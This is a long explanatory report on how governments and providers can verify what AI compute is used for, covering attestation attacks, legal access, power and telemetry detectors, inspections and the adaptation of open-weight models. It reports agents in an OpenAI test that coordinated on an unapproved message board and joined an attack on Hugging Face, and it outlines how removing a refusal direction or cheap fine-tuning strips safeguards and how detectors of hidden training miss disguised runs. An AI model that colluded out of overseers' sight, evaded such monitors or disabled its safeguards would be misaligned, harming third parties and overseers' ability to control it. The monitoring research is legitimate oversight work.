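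A second attack, on AMD processors, needed no physical access. A malicious host could read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued firmware updates.

Attestation also verifies what software is running more reliably than where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker could redirect a tenant's connection from the machine the tenant had checked to a compromised one. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee but much less well against a provider determined to cheat.

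### Courts and governments

A government can obtain much of what a provider can see by ordering the provider to hand it over, sometimes even when the data is stored abroad. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* recounts how Congress settled the dispute before the Supreme Court could rule. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction that receives a valid order must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored. Amazon, Microsoft and Google confirm that this applies to data in Europe, according to Techzine's *The challenges for European data sovereignty* (2025).

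Sources disagree on how often this would affect an ordinary customer. Bär & Karrer's *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026), by a Swiss law firm, stresses that an order needs a court, reasonable suspicion and a criminal investigation, and that administrative files rarely interest American prosecutors. But other officials can also seek access. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 orders under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. An order may also conflict with European restrictions on transfers to foreign authorities, leaving the provider to choose which law to break.

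European governments have begun to reduce their dependence on providers subject to foreign law. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that supports DigiD, the national login system. It confirmed the decision in October 2026, although there is no public evidence that American authorities ever sought DigiD data, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*. Switzerland dropped plans to run its electronic identity on Amazon's cloud, and a Swiss health-data tender in February 2026 excluded components that depend on foreign jurisdictions.

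In a cable of 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and object to European rules that exclude American providers from sensitive projects.

American cloud companies have tried to keep their European customers. Blocks and Files' *Data sovereignty in focus as Europe scrutinizes US cloud influence* (2025) lists Amazon's separate European cloud, which EU residents operate, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customer data in Europe, and Google's partnerships with local companies that sometimes hold the encryption keys. A provider that moves its servers and staff to Europe still has an American parent company. Having someone else hold the keys protects data better, because the provider can't decrypt stored files without them, but the data is still exposed during processing unless the customer also uses confidential computing.

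Most of these disputes concern public records. A developer that stores its weights with an American provider in Frankfurt would face much the same legal risk. Confidential computing could leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over except account, billing and usage records. But the developer would still rely on signatures from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American companies.

### Privacy and the case for metadata

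Heim and colleagues want overseers to use those records. They answer the privacy objection by arguing that providers already collect the data, that the scheme would apply only to the few companies able to train frontier models, and that nobody would need to read code or prompts. Officials could see anonymous totals, while individual records would stay with the provider unless there was a legal reason to release them.

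Metadata can be sensitive too, so the objection is stronger than this allows. A rival or a foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from the date, size and progress of a laboratory's next training run, and Heim and colleagues admit that some readings from inside a server could expose details of the customer's data. Customers that distrust the scheme could move to a country without one. A government could also take a system built to monitor a few frontier developers and use it to watch many more people, which is easier to prevent by law than by technical means.

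Metadata can show that a tenant had the capacity to pass a training threshold, and probably that it was training a model rather than serving users. Checking these things intrudes only modestly on privacy, and the overseer has little reason to open anyone's files. Metadata can't show which data went into a model, whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised, or what users asked the model to do.

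Misuse is the hardest case to detect. A hacker running a model on rented GPUs might need a lot of inference to find software flaws, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that this would stand out from the usage of a provider's other customers. They suggest combining weak signals, so that an unusual jump in use plus a content filter warning could justify inspecting particular logs. That would mean reading some customers' data, and they question whether providers could legally or affordably monitor at the necessary scale.

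### One provider's share of the picture

A provider's records cover only its own machines, so a developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several providers.

Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult to split a frontier training run among providers to stay below the threshold, because each generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of a next-generation run below it. The argument weakens as the largest models outgrow the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need at least 13 providers to hide the largest run estimated for 2026, at 1.3 × 10²⁷, but only two to hide a run slightly above the threshold.

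A provider can catch some of this by watching the rate of use as well as the total. A tenant that takes 37,000 H100s for 30 days and then leaves has used only about a third of 10²⁶ operations, but at that rate it would have reached the threshold in 90 days. The provider could ask the tenant where the work went next, but to check the answer it would have to compare records with its competitors, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law. Those records still would not cover the work that Google and Meta do on their own machines.

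## How to check what an owner's machines are computing

A company that runs its own AI chips has no cloud provider to meter its chip-hours or ask what it is running. An overseer that wants to check the company's reports must gather its own evidence, and better evidence usually requires closer access to the building, the chips or the workloads.

### From outside the fence

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, and Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat. Grid records can show roughly how much power a site uses. About 760 H100s need a megawatt, so the 37,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would draw about 50 megawatts throughout. A grid operator is unlikely to miss a customer of that size, although an owner with its own power plant may barely appear in the grid's records.

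Smaller runs are less conspicuous. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. One or two of today's racks draw roughly that much.

Total electricity use is also weak evidence of the kind of work being done, because climate simulations and financial models can keep a large computer as busy as training does. Ansari judged power monitoring ready for finding large clusters, but in April 2026 found no published study of how often other work would be mistaken for training.

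*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas hidden sites may be hard to find and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several of them. An overseer would count the chips at the factory or at declared sites and then monitor them. This works only if the first count is nearly complete, and estimates of smuggling into China suggest that hundreds of thousands of chips have already gone missing from legal supply chains.

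### The rhythm of a training run

Besides measuring total power use, a fast meter on a site's power supply can help distinguish synchronous training from a service that answers users. In synchronous training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and then start the next step together. Their power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. A service that answers users lacks this regular cycle because it keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

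Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the owner's control could detect the regular rhythm of training in a site's power use. Measurements from real data centres are proprietary, so they simulated five-minute power recordings of a site where one job took 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200.

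The beat's frequency drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector splits each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each piece. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per piece, that stands out most overall, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Sonar operators and astronomers use the same technique. The detector found at least 96% of the training jobs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, however much the frequency drifted. The fixed-frequency test found 98% when the frequency held steady but only 59% when it drifted by a tenth of a cycle a second.

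The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary billing data add up consumption over much longer periods, so they would be useless here, but a suitable meter is not unusual equipment.

A monitor that tests a site every five minutes runs 288 tests a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training job. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without such a job, the combined test raised three false alarms.

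Nobody has yet repeated this on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to devise the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings. Real inference could be more regular. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of documents overnight, might produce a rhythm similar to that of training. The detector recognises a rhythm but cannot show whether training caused it. It also cannot distinguish a small training run that the rules allow from a large one that they forbid.

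### From energy to operations

An overseer enforcing a compute threshold needs to know how many operations the machines performed. The power meter gives only the left-hand side of this equation:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead includes cooling and the power that idle chips draw. A companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100. It ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold spread, mainly because operations on numbers with fewer bits take less energy. The same electricity use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

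The remaining doubt is the amount of undeclared work that the checks cannot rule out, as a fraction of all the work the machine could have done in the period at its declared precision. With the power reading alone, the fraction is 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because the chip processes shorter numbers faster. Further checks, such as re-running the declared work, cut the fraction to as little as 0.059.

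Even that leaves room for a lot of hidden computation in a large cluster. At peak speed, 37,000 H100s would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, more than the EU's threshold. This assumes that the fraction for one A100 would hold for a large cluster of newer chips, which nobody has measured. The fractions are also upper limits, so an owner may be able to conceal less.

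### Measuring one chip at a time

With access to the servers, an overseer can measure individual chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 open-weight language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, in inference and in three kinds of training. They recorded each combination ten times, for 680 recordings, and made another 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Each recording lasted five seconds.

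The researchers' classifier first decides whether the work is AI and then whether it is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data, compared with about 55% for always guessing "training". Training is recognizable mostly by the step in which the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the current differs from that of the heavy arithmetic around it. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so the very fast probe was unnecessary.

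These are real measurements, unlike the simulated data centre, but they come from one chip running one job at a time. A frontier developer splits a single model over tens of thousands of chips, and the experiment does not show what the current in one of those chips would look like or how many chips an overseer would have to sample. The 97% also applies to an operator that is not trying to hide anything. The overseer would need to keep the probes in place and stop the owner from touching them, probably with its own staff on site.

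The chips' own readings are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Sampling them once a second does not slow the chip and exposes no weights or training data. The dataset covers 93 training workloads, 40 for inference and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulations (one tally in the paper gives 16 instead of 19). It contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one server.

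The classifier was correct 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest. If an overseer checked 1,000 servers once and none was training, it would have about 30 false alarms to investigate. A classifier trained on data from one kind of data-centre chip was still correct more than 90% of the time on another kind. One trained on data from consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so an overseer would need examples from hardware like the owner's.

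Eight GPUs are far fewer than a cluster contains. A more basic difficulty with an owner-operator is that the readings pass through software the owner controls and could alter. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would deliver the readings intact, which depends on controls built into the chips. The readings are easier to rely on in a cloud, where the provider controls the layer beneath a tenant's virtual machine.

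Detection rates in these experiments fall, sometimes below 50%, when an operator disguises its training in a way that is new to the detector.

### Checking the work against a declaration

An overseer can ask the owner to declare what each chip will run and then check that it runs nothing else, instead of trying to recognise training. Kimpson (2026) compared the two approaches in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200, a current probe, a small language model with 168 million weights and 23.4 hours of recordings.

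For the declaration check, Kimpson recorded the chip during permitted activity, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program learned what these recordings looked like, without needing examples of training, and raised an alarm when later recordings differed from them. The test day contained 188 complete bursts of undeclared training in the middle of declared work, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The check caught all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

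A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also caught all 188. When the chip ran undeclared calculations that were not AI, the declaration check was in alarm almost the whole time, while the classifier raised no alarm. Both results were correct, because the declaration check flags undeclared computation and the classifier flags training. Kimpson likens an alarm from the declaration check to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

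The classifier is unreliable on work that its makers did not anticipate. Kimpson took recordings of a model reading prompts and ran two classifiers on them, both published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled 2.4% of the recordings as training and the other labelled all of them as training. An overseer could not have known in advance which classifier to believe.

The declaration check has a different weakness, because it depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged every instance of it, although the work was legitimate. With a reference made from a few minutes of one session, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Errors like these are obvious to the overseer, but other faults in the reference can make the check miss training unnoticed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness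 the recordings and regularly test the monitor by running training of their own.

The false-alarm figure is also uncertain because only 28 minutes of the test consisted of declared inference, and the chip was idle for the rest. The data are consistent with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during inference. Kimpson did not test operators that adapt to the detector, several chips on one probe, or an owner that serves dozens of models and would need a reference for each.

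### When the operator does not know

An honest declaration can still leave out important information. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by setting tens of thousands of AI agents to work on security problems, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

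The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. Its staff had found an improvised message board during an earlier test on 27 June and had decided the test could continue.

If an overseer had asked in the second week of July what those machines were doing, OpenAI could have truthfully answered that they were running security tests. The detectors described above would probably have found nothing wrong, because running an agent is ordinary inference. OpenAI operated these machines but did not own all of them, since part of the system ran in a public cloud. An owner-operator would have had the same blind spot, without a cloud provider that might have noticed.

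### Inspectors on site

Inspecting a data centre in person needs no new technology. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips, compare the total with the owner's declaration and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if the owner's country allowed it.

A chip count shows only a site's computing capacity. To check how that capacity was used, Scher and Thiergart propose a ledger in which the owner records every job and its chip-hours. Inspectors would verify as many entries as they can, for example by re-running some of the jobs. The owner would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

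Ruling out a large run gets harder as the site grows. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 8 million H100-hours. A cluster of 37,000 H100s has about 80 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. Amazon's New Carlisle site, at 470,000 H100-equivalents, has about a billion in the same period, so inspectors would have to verify more than 99%, or about 92% to rule out a run of 10²⁶. A classifier that is wrong 2% or 3% of the time is not accurate enough to verify 99%.

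Re-running jobs is more exact, but it requires loading the owner's code, data and weights onto a computer that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the network connections at sites meant only for inference. If groups of, say, 128 chips have fast internal links and very slow links to everything else, they can still answer prompts but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. The method would not suit a site where the owner is also allowed to train models.

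Inspectors might also have to visit fairly small sites, because a developer might combine several clusters of around 5,000 chips. Most of the other technical methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 needed years of research. They had more confidence in interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have worked under other agreements and, unlike power meters, can reveal what a run was for.

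### Whether officials may enter

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

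The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" it, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can require the developer to switch off logging that would show what they looked at. It must state the access it wants and the deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

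These powers cover compute only as part of evaluating a particular model. Experts could examine the machines that serve that model, but it is much less clear that they could examine the rest of the cluster, where the developer might be training something it had not reported. The duty to provide access falls on the developer, so a developer that rents its machines has to arrange the access with its cloud company.

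Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. The developer would lose European customers, but the order would not stop its machines or prevent it from using the model internally.

The Future of Life Institute's outline of the regulation, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lists technical access, the choice of experts, written observations from developers, confidentiality and time limits, but does not mention inspecting premises.

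The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also includes a right to inspect. According to a European Parliament summary, the AI Office "may conduct all necessary remote or on-site inspections". Digital Policy Alert reports that the Office's new powers apply from 2 August 2026. They cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and the Office's remit includes systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border control and the courts.

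That wording seems broad enough to let inspectors into a data centre that runs such a chatbot, although it does not mention data centres. It would be harder to apply the power to a cluster that only trains models and runs no product. Most of the largest clusters are outside the EU, and the Office cannot send inspectors to Indiana or Tennessee on its own authority.

In the United States, a court can issue a warrant to search a data centre in a criminal investigation. But no federal law requires owners to declare their training runs, so a routine inspector would have no declaration to check the machines against. Britain has no compulsory scheme either. According to Ansari, its AI Security Institute has no legal mandate and tests models before release by agreement with the developers.

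## What renters and owners can examine and change

An organisation can directly examine and change the work it runs on a machine, whereas an inspector has to infer what the machine is computing from its power draw, its records or a re-run of its jobs. How much the organisation can examine and change depends partly on who owns the machine, but more on whether it has a copy of the model's weights.

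### Six layers

The table runs from model behavior down to cables and coolant. Each cell lists what the user can read or change at that layer.

| Layer | User of a hosted model | Tenant with a virtual machine | Renter of whole servers | Owner of chips and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Reads replies; alters prompts, tools and a few settings | Reads and alters everything, including filters | As for a virtual machine | As for a virtual machine |
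| Weights | Nothing | Reads and alters any weights it has a copy of | As for a virtual machine | As for a virtual machine |
| Training software | Supplies examples, where the provider offers tuning | Chooses or writes it | As for a virtual machine | As for a virtual machine |
| Operating system and drivers | Nothing | Its own system and driver, but not the hypervisor | Everything on the server | Everything on the server |
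| Firmware | Nothing | At most reads the version | Reads versions; the provider normally decides on updates | Chooses among versions the manufacturer has signed |
| Network and cooling | Nothing | A virtual network | Network settings on its own servers | Switches, cabling, power and cooling |

The top three rows barely change between a rented virtual machine and an owned data centre. A tenant that has downloaded an open-weight model can do anything to it that an owner can, as long as it rents enough memory. Owning the chips adds control only over the lower layers, and an owner without the weights cannot inspect the model. For example, the financing company that owns Anthropic's leased TPU racks cannot read Claude's weights. A company that calls a closed model from its own data centre gets the same replies as a customer who calls it from a laptop.

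### What a copy of the weights shows

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation before it produces a word. A user of a hosted model sees the words and sometimes the probabilities of a few alternatives. Someone with the weights can record the activations at every layer, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes.

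A researcher can run an open model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference roughly shows how the model represents refusal. If the researcher removes that pattern from the activations in later runs, many open models stop refusing almost entirely. People who can read and change a model's activations can therefore use that access to study a safeguard or to disable it.

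Users of a hosted model can still test its behaviour, but they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, and the provider may change either between tests. This distinction matters when customers run the model outside its maker's service. The French developer Mistral reports that its trillion-weight Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, but warns that the protections on its hosted service do not carry over to copies that customers run themselves, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

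A model's weights do not show what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A tenant can test any input it chooses but cannot test them all, so it could miss misbehavior that a developer trained the model to show only when a particular phrase or subject comes up. Someone studying the weights might miss it too.

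### How much memory retraining takes

A tenant that wants to change all of a model's weights needs far more memory than one that only runs it. The usual training method keeps five numbers for each weight. They are a working copy (2 bytes), the latest correction (2 bytes), a more precise copy (4 bytes) and two running averages of past corrections (4 bytes each), or 16 bytes in all. For a model with 70 billion weights:

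70 billion × 16 bytes = 1.12 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 14 of them just to hold these numbers. The activations need memory too, so most developers would use two servers with eight H100s each.

A developer can fine-tune a model laid out like Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on one H100 by leaving the original weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's calculations. Compressed to 4 bits each, the original weights take up about 35 gigabytes. The developer then adds two thin matrices beside each large matrix of weights. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has 67 million entries, while its adapter at a common size (rank 16) has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144. Across the whole model, the adapters have roughly 207 million weights, which take up 3.3 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The total is about 38 gigabytes, which leaves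 about half the chip's memory for activations.

Current open models are much larger. Amazon released Ergo, its first frontier-class open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights (Mint, *Amazon launches Ergo*), and the download is 626 gigabytes in its most compressed form and 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits (eTeknix, *Amazon Reveal Ergo*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

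| Model | Weights | Memory for full retraining | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mid-sized model | 70 billion | 1.12 TB | 14 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 17.6 TB | 220 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB | 560 |

Running these models takes much less. According to Mint, the compressed Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with more than three times an H100's memory. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Dell's model catalogue lists a single type of Dell server, built around Nvidia's B300.

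Memory is usually a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Retraining the 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens, roughly 7,500 long books, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Fourteen H100s at 35% utilisation would finish in about a day. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for each token, so 220 H100s could in principle retrain it on the same number of tokens in little more than an hour.

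Both jobs fall well below regulatory thresholds. The day's work on the smaller model is about 1/24,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the 220 chips for Ergo are under a third of the roughly 760 that can trigger the new BIS licence requirement. A provider checking its billing records for frontier training runs would have no reason to notice either job.

### What hosted services allow

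Some developers let customers tune a closed model without giving them the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a process in which a customer uploads examples of the answers it wants and gets a version of the model that produces such answers more reliably. The customised model stays on the provider's machines, so the customer can't see which weights changed or move the model elsewhere.

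OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off existing customers that had not used a tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI. Tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which customers could tune, on 14 January 2027.

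The closure may matter to few customers. Tessl reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, called it a strong signal that the average AI engineer doesn't want to fine-tune. Voss said a few companies, such as Cursor, train models more than ever, on their own clusters, while everyone else adjusts the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

Managed services can limit which open models a customer can import. Amazon's Bedrock, which runs models on machines Amazon manages, accepts an imported model only if its architecture is on an approved list. As of August 2026, the list omitted all five leading open models checked in *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, because of their design rather than their size. A tenant that wants to run its own altered version of one of them has to rent machines and manage the software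 itself.

Research-access programmes do little to close the gap between hosted and downloaded models. They have generally given approved researchers free credits for the ordinary interface, or a version of the model that refuses less. Customers' access may also depend on their standing with the developer. In its notice retiring a preview model for cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you" as the replacement. None of this access lets researchers record activations, so most independent work on models' internals uses open weights. The European Commission can demand a closed model's weights for an official evaluation, but an ordinary academic cannot.

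### Drivers, firmware and other companies' chips

Ownership starts to matter in the software and hardware layers below the model. A tenant with a virtual machine can usually choose the GPU driver, the program that passes work to the chip. Someone who rents the whole server can also cap the chips' power or clock speed on many machines.

Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, so a renter or owner can read and modify it. The part of the driver that applications call is closed source, as is the firmware. When the chip starts, it rejects any firmware that Nvidia has not digitally signed. An owner can install or decline an update but can't write one, and has no practical way to inspect everything the firmware does. A buyer therefore depends on the manufacturer to fix firmware faults, and a manufacturer that wanted to limit chips after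 sale would probably do it through the firmware.

With TPUs, one company controls more of these layers. Google designs the chip, signs its firmware, writes the software that translates programs into the chip's instructions, and in most cases also runs the data centre. A tenant can still retrain an open-weight model and record its activations much as it would on an Nvidia chip, because it controls the software that does those jobs. It has less freedom to rewrite the lowest-level calculations, since Google keeps the final stage of translation closed, and it normally can't buy a TPU to take apart. Anthropic leases racks outside Google's data centres, which gives it more say over the building and the network, but it presumably still relies on Google for firmware and the closed parts of the software.

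A model that runs on a cloud provider's chips is not necessarily tied to that provider. Amazon runs Ergo on its Trainium3 chips in Bedrock, but anyone can download the weights and run them on Nvidia GPUs. Software that a tenant has tuned closely to TPUs or Trainium takes more work to move.

Only an owner, or a landlord acting for the owner, can rewire a cluster or change its cooling. A tenant can't change the links between servers, so a provider can act as a partial safeguard. Scher and Thiergart propose inference-only sites with slow links between servers. A tenant at such a site would need the provider's help to speed up the links, whereas an owner could do so by installing new cables and switches.

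### Licences

A licence can restrict what someone does with a model or a driver, even on a machine they own. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Amazon released Ergo under its own licence, which permits commercial use. In 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most use in data centres, so a company could break the terms by using cards it owned in a data centre.

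Nothing in the weights enforces such license terms. The licensor has to find out about a breach and sue, and a company that uses a model only internally is unlikely to be caught. Use in a product is easier to detect. An outside developer worked out that Composer 2, the main in-house model of the coding tool Cursor, was a modified Chinese model before Cursor's maker acknowledged it.

### Who adapts open models

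That case is one of three in a 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China Select Committee. Over seven months, they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives most of the details.

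Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba, on a service provider's machines in the United States, so it can adapt the models without owning the hardware. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility", according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

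DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 families of Chinese models, its threshold for non-trivial use. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Anysphere went furthest by training Composer 2 on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That may be easier for it than for most companies, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

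Cost is a large part of the appeal of open models. Calling an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as calling a Chinese one, though the chairs did not calculate the cost of running an open model on one's own machines. At Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, spending on models had pushed gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after the company built a model on Kimi K3, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026).

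Nobody can count this use precisely, because running a downloaded model creates no billing record. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year from the largest repository of open models, and American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models there that others derived from Qwen. These figures describe what developers try and modify. American models still dominate among the general public, with 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

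### How strong the security argument is

The chairs compare these models with the cheap Chinese network equipment that small American carriers bought in the 2010s, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are harder to deal with because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Their most specific technical worry is that a model may behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. That is fair, but the researchers did measure a difference in the code, and the Chinese government has leverage over these developers and may have reasons to use it. However,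 a company with the weights can search for such behaviour much more thoroughly than a customer of a closed model can.

The risk also depends on what the model is used for. DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks files for tampering. Such precautions suit a program that summarises complaints, but are weaker for a model that writes thousands of lines of code a day, because reviewers can overlook a subtle flaw.

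When the inquiry began in April, Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that lawmakers also feared American companies were sharing large amounts of data with Chinese ones. That concern applies to models hosted in China, but a downloaded copy running on American machines, as at Airbnb, does not by itself send data to its developer.

Just Security (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, released an open model that can build complete hacking tools unaided. Someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. In late September and early October, an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. US government testers found that another DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with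 hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

But forbidding Airbnb to use Qwen would not stop a hacker from using Zhipu's model. Anyone with the weights of an American replacement could also strip its safeguards in much the same way. This evidence matters for deciding whether developers should release very capable weights, but it is of little help in deciding which country's models a food-delivery company should use.

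The dependence argument is also weaker for weights than it was for network equipment. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Companies could lose access to future versions as a result, but the copies they already hold would keep working. DoorDash's worst case of six months is far less disruptive than a national programme to remove hardware.

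Businesses have mostly opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to impose them, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Amazon and SpaceX had an obvious interest, since Amazon rents out the machines that such models run on and SpaceX owns Cursor. OpenAI is a more surprising signatory, because its closed models compete with the cheap Chinese ones.

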